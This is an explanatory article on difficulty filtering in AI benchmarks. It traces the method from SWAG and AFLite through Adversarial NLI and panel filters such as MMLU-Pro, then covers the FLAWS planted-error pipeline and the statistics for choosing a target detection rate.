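# Difficulty filtering in adversarially built benchmarks

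## What is a difficulty filter, and why do benchmark builders use one?

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test cases that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Each test case, called an item, may be an exam question, a programming task, or a scientific paper containing a deliberate mistake (a planted error). Researchers give every model the same items, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right, so the score depends on which items the builders chose as well as on the model.

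Builders now often use models to help choose a benchmark's items. They collect more candidate items than they need, run one or more existing models on them, and discard those that the models handle too easily. The rule for discarding items is called a difficulty filter. Builders have used some version of it for tests of commonsense reasoning, expert knowledge, programming and error detection. Researchers often describe the resulting benchmarks as adversarial because the builders chose items that were hard for particular models.

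Suppose a team plants one error in each of ten sound papers to test how well language models find the errors. A model that flags something, whether an error in a paper, a bug in a program or a toxic comment, is called a detector. The team runs one detector over the ten papers and it catches seven of the errors, so its detection rate on this pool is 70 percent. The team discards those seven papers and releases the other three. The detector whose results determined which papers to discard is the filter model, and the three remaining papers are the kept set.

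The filter model's same answers score zero out of three on the kept set, though the model hasn't changed since it caught seven out of ten. A second detector that also caught seven of the original ten could score anything from zero to three on the kept set, depending on how many misses it shares with the filter model.

"Detection rate" can also describe a single item. Language models often give different answers to the same input, so a builder can run a detector on one item many times and record how often it finds the error. An error that the detector finds in two runs out of ten has a detection rate of 20 percent. The builder can then set a target rate, which is the highest detection rate an item may have and still stay in the benchmark. For benchmarks of questions or programming tasks, the counterpart of the detection rate is the solve rate, or share of correct answers. When a builder combines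 the results of several filter models, the group is called a panel.

### Cutting down a pool, or writing until the model fails

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways builders can select items that are hard for a model. In adversarial filtering, the builder takes an existing pool of items and removes those that are easy for a filter model. In model-in-the-loop collection, people write new items while a model answers them live, and they keep writing until the model gets one wrong.

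A filter can only remove items. The ones it keeps are unchanged, and the builder can go back to the full pool to see what was removed. A writer who gets live feedback from the model can change what they write in response. If the model fails on an idiom, the writer can try more idioms, and the items gradually come to reflect that one model's weaknesses. The builder then has no pool written without the model's influence to compare them with.

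### SWAG and HellaSwag

Adversarial filtering began as a way to choose wrong answers for multiple-choice questions. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built *SWAG* as a large test of everyday inference. Each item gives the caption of a moment in a video and the first words of the next caption, then offers four possible endings. If a woman has just sat down at a piano, the sensible ending is that she puts her fingers on the keys. The correct ending was easy to get because it came from the video's real next caption, but good wrong endings were harder. People who write wrong answers leave unintended stylistic clues, known as annotation artifacts, such as a typical length or a favourite word. A classifier can score well by learning these clues without understanding the scene.

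Zellers and colleagues therefore had a language model generate 1,023 candidate wrong endings for every context. They split the data at random and trained a group of small classifiers on one part to tell real endings from generated ones. In the other part, they found generated endings that the classifiers easily ranked below the real one and replaced some of them with more convincing candidates. They then repeated the process with a new random split. The classifiers could use only stylistic features, such as length, common words and how predictable the wording was. Over many rounds, their accuracy fell from about 60 percent to near chance. Crowd workers then vetted the results. People scored 88 percent on the finished set of 113,000 questions, while the best models of the day scored less than 60 percent.

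That gap did not last, as BERT, a language model from Google, soon reached over 86 percent. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how by removing information from BERT's input. When they hid the context and left only the four endings, accuracy only fell from 86.7 to 74.8 percent. When they also shuffled the words in each ending, it was still 60.4 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. BERT had mostly learned to spot machine-written text from traces that the shallow classifiers of 2018 could not detect.

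To fix this, Zellers and colleagues built HellaSwag with a stronger filter model, BERT itself. They also replaced the old text generator with OpenAI's GPT and added how-to articles from the website WikiHow. The generator mattered as much as the filter. With SWAG's original generator, filtering never pushed BERT below roughly 75 percent, because the generator left the same traces in every candidate ending. With GPT's endings, BERT fell below 30 percent. On the final 70,000 questions, people scored 95.6 percent and the larger version of BERT scored 47.3, still the best result of any model they tried. Zellers and colleagues concluded that benchmarks have to evolve along with the models, with a new round of filtering whenever the models improve. On that view, how long a filter remains useful depends on the strength of the filter model.

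### AFLite step by step

The SWAG method needed a huge surplus of generated wrong answers and retrained the filter model in every round, which takes a lot of computation when that model is as large as BERT. *WinoGrande* (2019), a large set of commonsense puzzles, introduced a lighter procedure called AFLite that avoids both problems. It removes whole items from an existing dataset and uses the large model only once. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) later supplied the theory behind AFLite in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* and tested the method on several well-known datasets.

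Their main case was SNLI, a collection of some 550,000 sentence pairs for a task that researchers call natural language inference. Given a premise and a second sentence, the hypothesis, a model must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false, or leaves the matter open. With the settings that Le Bras and colleagues used for SNLI, the procedure runs like this:

1. Represent the items. Train a capable language model (here RoBERTa, a successor of BERT) on a random tenth of the data, and set that tenth aside for good. Use the model to turn each remaining item into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises the text.
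2. Train weak classifiers on random subsets. Draw 50,000 items at random and fit a simple linear classifier that predicts an item's label from its embedding. Do this 64 times with a fresh draw each time.
3. Score how predictable each item is. Every classifier predicts the labels of the items it did not train on. An item's predictability score is the number of correct predictions for it divided by the number of all predictions for it.
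4. Remove the most predictable items. Rank the items by score and discard up to 10,000 from the top, but only those with a score of at least 0.75.
5. Go back to the second step with the smaller dataset. Stop when fewer than 10,000 items reach the threshold, or when the dataset has shrunk to a minimum size fixed in advance.

If an item was left out of the training draw 60 times and the classifiers labeled it correctly 50 of those times, its score is 0.83 and it is a candidate for removal. If they labeled it correctly 40 times, its score is 0.67 and it stays.

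The filter uses weak linear classifiers, even though stronger ones are available, because they can exploit only simple patterns in the embedding. If one reliably predicts the label of an item it has never seen, the item probably shares some regularity with thousands of others, and a model can get it right without working out what the sentences mean. One removed pair has a premise about a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand and the hypothesis that a man smiles. Nearly every word of the hypothesis is already in the premise. In a pair that survived, people throw tomatoes at each other and the hypothesis says they are having a food fight, so the words alone are little help in predicting the label.

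Repeating the filtering also matters, because an item may be predictable only because the model can learn from many similar ones, and its score changes once those are removed. Le Bras and colleagues checked this by filtering SNLI in a single pass with a single model, down to the same size as the set from the full procedure. RoBERTa scored 72.1 percent on the single-pass set, against 62.6 percent on the other.

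RoBERTa had scored 92.6 percent before filtering. The filter cut the training data from 550,000 pairs to 92,000, which would lower the score by itself, but RoBERTa still scored 88.3 percent when trained on a random subset of the same size. The smaller training set therefore accounts for about four points of the thirty-point drop. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1 to 77.8 percent, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove some items that are easy but contain no shortcut.

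In AFLite, the large model supplies embeddings, and small classifiers trained on them answer the items. In the example of the ten planted errors, the model answers the items directly.

### Adversarial NLI

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), the best-known case of writing against a live model, appeared between the first and second AFLite papers. It used the same inference task as SNLI but had people find the hard items. A paid writer received a short passage and a target label, such as "definitely incorrect", and had to write a statement that fitted the label. The model answered at once, and the writer saw the probability it gave each label. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round of collection and ten times in later rounds. If the model was wrong, two other people checked that the writer's label was correct, and a third broke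 ties.

The writers faced a stronger model in each of three rounds. The first round used BERT. In the second, writers faced a RoBERTa model picked at random from a set for each turn, so that they could not just learn the quirks of one. For the third, Nie and colleagues trained the RoBERTa models on the data from the earlier rounds and added passages from news, fiction and other sources. The work got harder for the writers, whose average number of tries rose from 3.4 in the first round to 6.4 in the second and third. The share of statements that produced a confirmed model error dropped from 18 percent to between 8 and 9 percent.

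Nie and colleagues built the test sets entirely from confirmed errors. The first-round BERT model therefore scored zero on its own round's test set, like the filter model with its three leftover errors. The later opponents did a little better because each was a mixture of models, but they still scored well below the guessing floor, the 33 percent that random answering would give with three balanced labels.

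### Panels of models

AFLite and Adversarial NLI date from when a benchmark came with a training set and researchers trained a model for each task. Newer language models can answer questions straight from a prompt, so builders can use a much simpler filter, which asks a panel of several models each question and counts the correct answers. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) gives the general rule that the builder drops every candidate question that at least a threshold number of panel members answer correctly. Three well-known benchmarks show how much the details vary.

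To build *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) started from MMLU, a widely used exam of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Their panel had eight small open models: four versions of Llama 2, two versions of Yi-6B, and one each of Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They removed every question that more than four of the eight answered correctly, 5,886 in all. Lucky guesses alone would rarely remove a question. The questions had four options at this stage, so if all eight models guessed blindly and independently, five or more would be right on only about 3 percent of questions.

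BigCodeBench-Hard is a selection of 148 tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. According to Hugging Face's *Announcing BigCodeBench-Hard, and More* (2024), the developers used every model on the public leaderboard as the panel and kept tasks that fewer than half of those models solved. A task also had to resemble a real question from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, require more than two software libraries, and have a reference solution longer than the average of 426 tokens (word fragments). Together, these criteria account for the small size of the final set.

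Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used a much stricter rule for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions. They checked each question against frontier models before a contributor could submit it. Questions with an image went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. If a question called for an exact written answer, every model had to get it wrong. At most one model could answer a multiple-choice question correctly.

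The rule allows one success because a model can guess correctly by luck. If six models guess blindly and independently on a question with five options, at least one will be right about 74 percent of the time, so a rule that required all six to fail would discard most such questions because of lucky guesses. Allowing one success lowers the share discarded to about 34 percent. In the paper's main text, the multiple-choice rule is instead that the models must do worse on average than random guessing. The two versions agree for a text question with six models and five options, since one success in six is 17 percent and chance is 20 percent. They disagree for an image question, where one success among four models is 25 percent, which is above chance.

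*Humanity's Last Exam* also doesn't fit neatly into either way of selecting against a model. Its final check resembles a panel filter, but much of the process was writing against an opponent. The contributors were academics who could run the model check as they wrote their questions, and when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged them to change details such as the number of options. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 stumped the models and went on to human reviewers.

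### Why builders filter

Benchmark builders most commonly use a difficulty filter because of saturation, the point at which the leading models score so high that a benchmark can hardly register further progress. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on MMLU in March 2023. More than a year later, Wang and colleagues report, most of the leading models still scored between 86 and 87 percent, although other tests showed that they had clearly improved. Phan and colleagues give the same motive for *Humanity's Last Exam*. The models available at its release scored between 2.7 and 13.4 percent, and they say these low scores are "partially by design", given how they selected the questions. They also thought it plausible that models would pass 50 percent by the end of 2025. The pace of saturation has worried builders for some time. According to Nie and colleagues, machines took around 15 years to come close to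 human performance on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and about 7 to surpass it on the image collection ImageNet. GLUE, a set of language tests, needed a harder successor within about a year.

A related reason is that many items do not separate models. If two models both solve or both fail an item, it adds nothing to the difference between their scores. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and two models both solve 900 of them. On the other 100, one model solves 60 and the other solves 50. Their scores are 96 and 95 percent, which looks like a tie. Removing the 900 items both models solve changes the scores to 60 and 50 percent.

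Removing the easy items does not make the comparison more precise, because the lead is still ten items. A test that compares two models item by item uses only the items on which they disagree, and none of those are removed. Li cites a study that found this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems. Among the top thirty submissions, no two neighbours in the ranking were statistically distinguishable. Rescoring them on the problems that some but not all of the top twenty had solved spread the scores out and swapped three pairs of neighbours, but the test still could not distinguish any neighbouring pair. Removing easy items makes a ranking easier to read, but to make it more reliable, a builder has to replace them with new items on which the models differ.

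GPT-4o led its predecessor, GPT-4-Turbo, by about 1 point on MMLU and leads it by 9 points on *MMLU-Pro*, but the difficulty filter surely doesn't account for all 9 points. Wang and colleagues also raised the number of options from four to as many as ten and added questions from other sources. Many of the added questions need several steps of calculation. The published comparison does not separate the filter's effect from the effects of these other changes.

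SWAG and AFLite filter data to remove shortcuts, so the case for filtering here is about validity more than difficulty. On SNLI, Le Bras and colleagues trained a version of RoBERTa that received only the hypothesis. Nobody can tell whether a premise supports a hypothesis without reading the premise, so such a model should score roughly a third on a valid test. It scored 72 percent before filtering and 48.5 percent after. The filter removed much of the shortcut, though not all of it, and nobody had to identify the shortcut first. Filtering is attractive mainly because it also catches clues that no one has noticed, whereas a researcher can write a rule only against clues she knows about.

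Money comes into it as well. Running a model on a long benchmark costs computing time and fees, and an item that every model solves costs as much to run as any other. For BigCodeBench-Hard this was the stated reason to filter. After matching their tasks to questions on Stack Overflow, the developers still had 626, which Hugging Face calls "infeasible for evaluation", so they cut further by difficulty. The announcement recommends the resulting 148 tasks to people with a limited budget. (Whether the discarded tasks covered ground that the others do not is a separate objection.)

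Builders also filter planted errors because the first ones that come to mind tend to be superficial, such as a number that contradicts the table beside it, and a capable detector finds these at once. SWAG had a similar weakness, since its generator produced wrong answers in a recognisable style that a stronger model eventually learned.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten open-access psychology papers, ten in each, to see how many of them AI systems would find. He worked with Anthropic's model Claude and drew on a list of 62 kinds of error, from faulty statistics to unsupported causal claims. The first version was useless because the errors were too basic, and the benchmark was saturated as soon as he ran language models on it.

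Litvak needed several attempts to make errors that were hard enough, and it helped to delete text as well as alter it. He removed a statistical transformation that the analysis required from one paper, and the sentence explaining how the authors had calculated their main measure from another. The text that remains after such a deletion contains nothing wrong, so a reader has to know what a sound paper would include and notice that it is missing.

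On the final version, the systems caught between 30 and 71 of the 100 errors. GPT-5.5 on its high reasoning setting caught the most, and Reviewer3, a commercial reviewing tool, caught the fewest. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. Litvak ran the tests between March and June 2026 and points out that several of the systems have had upgrades since, so the spread of scores is more informative than the order. He did not measure false alarms. A system that raises more complaints has more chances to hit a planted error, and the more successful systems did tend to raise more.

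Litvak gives no numerical cutoff for how hard an error had to be to find. He revised the set by hand until the models no longer found nearly all the errors, which is closer to writing errors against a live model than to filtering a pool of them. This is manageable with ten papers, but it would be a lot of work for a benchmark such as *FLAWS* (2025), which has 713 pairs of a paper and a planted error. At that scale, builders have good reason to use a filter model to sort the errors.

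## How does a benchmark of planted errors apply the filter?

Xi, Rao, Payan and Shah built *FLAWS* by having two language models, OpenAI's GPT 5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, plant errors in machine-learning papers. Each model then screened its own errors for difficulty. Every step is automatic, from choosing which claim to attack to discarding errors that are too easy.

Xi and colleagues started with 623 papers from ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Peer review gave some assurance that the papers were sound, which matters because a detector gets no credit for finding a mistake that was already in the paper. All the papers had first appeared online after January 2025, so the models were less likely to have seen the originals in training. The team also needed each paper's LaTeX source, the marked-up text used to typeset it, because models edit LaTeX more reliably than a PDF.

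### Writing an error against a claim

Litvak planted errors drawn from a list of error types. Xi and colleagues decided against such a list because it is bound to have gaps and can produce errors that have little to do with a paper's argument. They have the model read the source, list the paper's main falsifiable claims, and alter one or more passages to undermine each claim. The model returns the original and altered passages and an explanation of what is now wrong.

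In early trials the models sometimes wrote superficial errors, so Xi and colleagues tightened the instructions. Each error had to be conceptual, fit the surrounding text and be detectable from the paper alone. It could not simply contradict the sentence next to it, and a master's student who had not read the paper closely should not find it easily. The builders therefore asked for difficult errors before any filtering began. GPT 5 wrote 9,154 errors, about 15 per paper, and Gemini wrote 4,025, or six to seven per paper.

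One of Gemini's errors is in a paper about reviewers who collude to get assigned each other's submissions. The paper claims that colluders can get assigned up to 30 percent of their group's papers while evading detection algorithms. Its simulated conference matches reviewers to papers by a score, which doubles if the reviewer bids for the paper. Gemini changed the formula so that a bid adds a flat 0.1 instead. For a reviewer and a paper with a text similarity of 0.52, which Gemini gives as the average in one of the datasets, the score without a bid is 0.26. A bid raises it to 0.52 under the original formula but only to 0.36 under Gemini's. The new formula looks reasonable on its own, and a reader has to work out that such a weak bid could hardly produce the paper's results.

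A new session of the model that wrote the error, with no memory of writing it, then checks whether the error is valid. The altered passage must introduce a real error, and it must not announce the error or merely point out a weakness that the paper already had. This check removed 49 of GPT 5's errors and 17 of Gemini's, less than 1 percent of each. Either nearly all the errors were valid or the models failed to reject invalid errors they had written. Human readers later rejected a somewhat larger share of a sample.

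### The prompt filter

The difficulty filter has two stages. In the first, the prompt filter, another fresh instance of the writing model receives the claim, the original and altered passages, the explanation and the full source. It decides whether a language model would easily find the error given only the PDF and a request to review it. The prompt defines a sufficiently hard error as one "identified on average less than around 20% of the time". The model replies with one of two fixed phrases, and Xi and colleagues keep or discard the error accordingly.

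The target rate of 20 percent appears only in the wording of this prompt. The model can see the answer and makes a yes-or-no prediction about how often another model would succeed, without estimating a percentage. Nobody runs a detector at this stage.

Knowing the answer could bias the forecast in either direction. An error can look obvious once someone has pointed it out. But the instance that judges the error also reads the explanation, which may include an argument that the error is hard to spot. Gemini's explanation of the collusion error, for example, ends with the claim that the error is non-trivial, because the formula looks plausible at a glance and seeing the flaw takes some knowledge of how assignment algorithms work.

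GPT 5 discarded 81 percent of its valid errors at this stage (7,383 of 9,105). Gemini, with the same prompt, discarded 16 percent (635 of 4,008).

### Putting the error into the paper

The remaining errors have to go into the LaTeX source. Language models are unreliable at giving numerical positions in a text, so the writing model quotes the passage to replace and a program looks for it. If the program finds no exact match, it takes the closest passage if the similarity is above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise it drops the error, because a lower score often means the model misquoted the paper or made the passage up. This step removed 364 of GPT 5's errors and 402 of Gemini's. These removals are unrelated to difficulty, but the main table of counts in *FLAWS* includes them in the step for removing easy errors.

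Changing one passage can also make others wrong. For example, if an algorithm's description is altered, a later statement about its running time may no longer hold. A fresh instance of the writing model therefore lists every passage that the error affects, and the answer key consists of these passages and the altered ones. For the collusion paper, Gemini added five passages to the key that report how well the colluders did, including a sentence with the 30 percent figure.

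### The search

In the second difficulty stage, a fresh instance of the model that wrote the error has to find it, so GPT 5 and Gemini each filter their own errors. The instance receives the altered source and is told that someone modified the paper to break one of its claims, but not which one. It returns up to ten passages, with the most serious problem first, and none may be longer than the longest passage in the answer key. If any of them matches any passage in the key, Xi and colleagues discard the error.

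To decide whether two passages match, a program counts the word edits that separate them. The word-level Levenshtein distance, d(x, y), is the smallest number of words one must insert, delete or substitute to turn passage x into passage y. The similarity is then:

S(x, y) = 1 − d(x, y) / max(|x|, |y|)

Here |x| and |y| are the lengths of the passages in words. Identical passages score 1, and the error counts as found if the similarity is above 0.5. Xi and colleagues set that threshold by hand on a few examples to match human judgment.

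Suppose the answer key contains the sentence "We tune the learning rate on the test set", which has nine words. The model returns "tune the rate on the test set". Deleting two words, "We" and "learning", turns the first into the second, so the similarity is 1 − 2/9, or 0.78, and the error counts as found.

The formula alone would unfairly penalize a model that quotes only part of a longer passage. If the key held a 45-word passage containing that sentence and the model quoted the sentence exactly, the other 36 words would count as edits and the similarity would be only 0.2. The program therefore also compares every run of consecutive sentences in one passage with the whole of the other, in both directions, and keeps the highest score, which is 1 in this case.

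The measure compares words and their order, not meaning. The harmless sentence "We report accuracy on the test set" is four edits away from the nine-word sentence in the example, which gives a similarity of 0.56 and a false match. False matches like this should be rarer with longer passages, and most planted errors span a few sentences.

In a trial on 20 papers outside the benchmark, Xi and colleagues compared the program's judgements with their own reading of 190 attempts to find an error. The program recognised 79 percent of the 42 real finds they counted, and 69 percent of the finds it reported were real. A missed find leaves an easy error in the benchmark, and a false one may cause the filter to remove a hard error.

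For the finished benchmark, Xi and colleagues added a language model as a second judge alongside edit similarity, and they count an error as found if either method reports a match. In the trial, this raised the share of real finds recognised to 90 percent and barely changed the share of false ones. On a later sample of 253 attempts on which two human annotators agreed, the combined method differed from them in seven. The filter uses edit similarity alone, so it is less likely than the final scoring to count an error as found.

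One advantage of the filter is that the model quotes from the same LaTeX source as the answer key. In the final test, detectors read PDFs, where formulas come out differently from the LaTeX. When xAI's Grok 4 correctly quoted the altered formula in the collusion paper, its quote had a similarity of only 0.62 to the answer key, and the second judge missed the match.

Neither method checks why a detector picked a passage. A detector that quotes the collusion paper's 30 percent result to criticize the choice of dataset gets the same credit as one that identifies the weak bids. In the filter, such a coincidence removes the error from the benchmark. Litvak instead had a language model check whether each complaint matched a planted error, though his first methods were too simple and he needed several attempts to get this working.

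The search removed 726 of GPT 5's remaining 1,358 errors and 1,411 of Gemini's 2,971, about half in each case. The same models had just predicted that all of these errors would be hard to find, but the hint about a broken claim probably made them easier.

### How much each stage removed

Xi and colleagues then compiled the altered sources into PDFs, since human reviewers normally read papers as PDFs. Some sources failed to compile because of missing files or other dependencies. If a paper still had several errors written by the same model, they picked one at random.

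| Stage | GPT 5: errors left | GPT 5: removed | Gemini: errors left | Gemini: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 9,154 | – | 4,025 | – |
| Validity check | 9,105 | 49 (under 1%) | 4,008 | 17 (under 1%) |
| Prompt filter | 1,722 | 7,383 (81%) | 3,373 | 635 (16%) |
| Text matching | 1,358 | 364 (21%) | 2,971 | 402 (12%) |
| Search | 632 | 726 (53%) | 1,560 | 1,411 (47%) |
| PDF compilation | 468 | 164 (26%) | 1,287 | 273 (18%) |
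| One error per paper | 265 | 203 (43%) | 448 | 839 (65%) |

(The percentages are shares of the errors that reached each stage.)

The 265 and 448 errors make up the benchmark's 713 pairs of a paper and an error. There were only 623 papers to begin with, so at least 90 must appear twice, once with an error by each model. The benchmark includes about 3 percent of the errors that GPT 5 wrote and 11 percent of Gemini's.

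Both models followed the same procedure, but their halves of the benchmark were filtered quite differently in practice. The prompt filter removed 91 percent of the errors that GPT 5 discarded as too easy, but only 31 percent of those that Gemini discarded. GPT 5's half therefore depends mainly on forecasts, while Gemini's depends mainly on what Gemini found when it searched. Errors that failed the prompt filter never reached the search, so nobody knows how many of its 7,383 rejects GPT 5 would have missed.

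GPT 5 may have written more easy errors, since it wrote more than twice as many errors per paper as Gemini, or it may be a harsher judge. All five models in the final test found GPT 5's surviving errors less often than Gemini's. Xi and colleagues suggest that GPT 5 may write errors that are harder to find, or that Gemini may have let more easy ones through. Each model screened only its own errors, and having each screen the other's would help to separate these explanations.

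The gap also appears outside machine-learning papers. Xi and colleagues ran the same pipeline on 100 papers from conferences on computer security, software engineering, programming languages and computer systems. GPT 5's prompt filter removed 83 percent of 1,726 valid errors, and Gemini's removed 18 percent of 741.

The filter also changed the mix of errors. The models sorted their errors into categories, such as mistakes in a proof, in the paper's assumptions or in the implementation of a method. GPT 5's prompt filter kept 25 percent of the assumption errors but only 4 percent (96 of 2,186) of the implementation errors. Implementation errors fell from 24 percent of GPT 5's valid errors to 6 percent of its half of the benchmark, which has 16 of them. Gemini's search removed 61 percent of the algorithm and proof errors that reached it, compared with 44 percent of the assumption errors. Gemini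 also wrote 18 valid errors in reported results, but none are in the benchmark.

Survival also depended on where the error was in the paper. Of Gemini's valid errors, 31 percent of those confined to the introduction survived the search, compared with 47 percent of those confined to the experiments and results. Xi and colleagues read some of the errors before and after filtering and found four main reasons for removal. The removed errors were mathematically trivial, contradicted another part of the paper, described a method that obviously could not work, or went against a well-known principle of the field. A benchmark builder would want to remove such errors, so this informal evidence suggests that the filter was removing the right kind of item.

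### More models or more runs

In *FLAWS*, whether an error survives depends on one model, but other planted-error benchmarks have used several. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) gave models two versions of a proposed machine-learning experiment, one with a planted flaw, and asked which was sounder. They showed each pair in both orders and dropped those that a subset of the models got right both times, which left 1,858 pairs. Scoring a choice between two options doesn't require an answer key of passages or a measure of edit similarity, but guessing works more often, since a model that picks at random will be right in both orders a quarter of the time. Ebadian and colleagues checked validity before this step and state that the difficulty filter "is not a validity filter".

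*SciReview*, a 2026 benchmark in which experts plant errors by hand, tested those errors against several frontier models and used the results to sort the errors into a baseline tier and a challenging one. The benchmark can therefore include relatively easy errors.

Planted errors can be hard to find without a difficulty filter. In *PaperAudit-Bench*, Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models plant 10 to 20 errors in each of 220 conference papers. Their main text describes quality control for failed or implausible errors but no step that removes easy ones. The errors are hard to find largely because the papers are long, and a detector can catch many of them only by comparing distant sections.

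Xi and colleagues could also have run the same filter model several times. They acknowledge that repeated runs could remove a few more errors, because a model's answers vary. They ran the filter once because each run was very costly and further runs would bring diminishing gains. A single pass took more than 13,000 forecasts, each with the full source of a paper in the prompt, and more than 4,300 searches through whole papers. Each error that reached the search therefore got only one attempt, which is too few to estimate how often the model would find it.

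## How is a target such as under 20 percent detection set, and is it met?

A target of 20 percent is incomplete until the builder specifies whose detection rate it limits and under what conditions. Test theorists have long measured an item's difficulty by the share of test takers who answer it correctly. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) applies this measure to AI, with a set of models as the test takers. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also defines difficulty for a single model, as the probability that it succeeds when its answers vary from run to run. That probability depends on what counts as success, because a task that is hard to solve in one attempt may be much easier in several.

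The prompt that Xi and colleagues wrote for FLAWS leaves most details of the detection target undefined. Its figure of about 20 percent is an average, which could be over repeated runs of one model or over several models. The prompt also sets no limit on how many problems the reviewing model may raise, and no standard for how closely one of them must match the planted error.

### A guess, a measurement or a count

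Builders can check an item against a target in three ways. One is to have a model estimate whether the item meets the target, as in the FLAWS prompt filter. This takes little compute because no detector has to search the paper.

A builder can also measure the rate by running a detector on the same item many times. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, do this as part of Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, a method that tests language models on items near the limit of their ability. They ran nine models 40 times each on every candidate item, which produced 180,000 responses for the 500 candidates in each of four categories. At a true rate of 20 percent, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 40), or about 6 percentage points, so 40 runs cannot reliably tell an item at 20 percent from one at 30 percent. Running a detector 40 times on each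 of the 4,329 errors that reached the search in FLAWS would have required more than 173,000 searches through whole papers.

The remaining option is to run each model in a panel once and count the correct answers. MMLU-Pro did this and kept questions that at most four of eight models answered correctly. A count covers several models in a few runs, but it doesn't show each model's success rate. The expected count is four whether four models always answer correctly and the other four never do, or all eight answer correctly half the time. The count is also noisy. If each of eight models independently has a 60 percent chance of answering a question correctly, the question still has a 41 percent chance of staying in the benchmark. Li notes that the results for each model in the MMLU-Pro panel are not available, so nobody can check how many of the benchmark's questions were borderline.

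### Information and headroom

Xi and colleagues give no reason in their description of the filter for choosing 20 percent. The case for a figure of roughly that size depends on how much a builder cares about measuring current models compared with future ones.

The usual starting point is a model of test results that the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each test taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty β, and the probability of success depends only on the difference between them:

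p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Under this model, the information that one answer gives about ability is p(1 − p). Doubling this information halves the variance of the ability estimate. If a detector almost always finds an error, or almost never does, the result of another attempt is nearly certain and adds little information. Information peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to 0.16, or 64 percent of the peak, when p = 0.2. For a detector with a 20 percent chance on every item, the 713 errors in FLAWS would give about as much information as 456 errors at 50 percent. Human exams have the same problem. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* that items that are too easy or too hard do less to distinguish test takers of different ability.

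A builder who only wanted to measure today's models would therefore choose items that those models solve about half the time. But models improve, and a low starting rate leaves them room to improve, often called headroom. Suppose that each new generation of detectors quadruples the odds of finding an error (the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it). The table gives the detection rate for three kinds of error, with the information as a share of its peak in brackets.

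| Starting point | Today | One generation later | Two generations later | Three generations later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found half the time | 50% (100%) | 80% (64%) | 94% (22%) | 98% (6%) |
| Found a fifth of the time | 20% (64%) | 50% (100%) | 80% (64%) | 94% (22%) |
| Found a twentieth of the time | 5% (19%) | 17% (57%) | 46% (99%) | 77% (71%) |

An error with a detection rate that starts at 20 percent gives at least 64 percent of the maximum information for two generations, while one that starts at 50 percent does so for only one. Errors that start at 5 percent would last longer, but a builder would need about five times as many of them today to match the precision of items at 50 percent. So 20 percent is a reasonable compromise for a benchmark meant to last a few years, although the same argument would support 15 or 30 percent.

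The calculation assumes that a detector cannot succeed by luck, but random answering gets 10 percent of ten-option questions right. If a model's 20 percent includes such guesses, the information is about 0.05 instead of 0.16 under the standard extension of the Rasch model. A low target therefore loses more information with multiple-choice questions than with planted errors, where a lucky hit is less likely.

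### Comparing pass-rate windows

Wang, Yu and Zhang compared 15 rules for choosing items, including keeping every item. Their four categories were refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look harmful, following detailed instructions, and holding to a correct answer under pressure from the user. They judged each rule by how precisely the remaining items placed the nine models on a scale, how much of the original information they preserved, and how well the results fitted the Rasch model.

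Several of the rules kept only items whose average pass rate across the nine models fell within a set window. Narrow windows keep individually informative items, but they discard so many that the total information falls. In the harmful-requests category, a window from 5 to 95 percent kept 306 of the 500 items and 93 percent of the information. A window from 20 to 80 percent kept 148 items and 62 percent of the information, and one from 40 to 60 percent kept 40 items and 19 percent. In three of the four categories, the narrowest window left so few items that the fitted model predicted held-out results worse than assuming a pass rate of 50 percent everywhere.

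Wide windows on the average had a different problem, as they could keep items that give almost no information about any model's ability. If eight models always pass an item and the ninth never does, the average is 89 percent, which is inside the window from 5 to 95 percent, even though every model's result is certain. Wang, Yu and Zhang therefore considered each model separately and kept an item if at least one of the nine passed it between 20 and 80 percent of the time. This rule kept between 183 and 416 items per category and, on average, 93 percent of the information. The same rule with a window from 30 to 70 percent met their other requirements equally well but kept only 82 percent of the information.

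All of these windows are centred on 50 percent, so the comparison does not test a target such as "under 20 percent". The winning rule discards any item that all nine models pass less than 20 percent of the time, while the FLAWS filter is meant to keep such items. Wang, Yu and Zhang have a different aim, which is to estimate the ability of existing models precisely. When a new model falls outside the range of the nine, they generate new items near its limit. They tried the method on five new models in the four categories, and seven of the 20 ability estimates fell outside the range, six of them above it. Builders who release a fixed set and cannot keep adding to it have to include items hard enough for future models from the start.

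### What a missed run shows

A builder who cannot do 40 runs may run a detector a few times and keep only the errors it misses every time. An error with a true detection rate of p is kept after n independent runs with probability (1 − p)^n. On average, a single run keeps 80 percent of errors with a detection rate of 20 percent, but it also keeps 50 percent of those with a rate of 50 percent and 20 percent of those with a rate of 80 percent.

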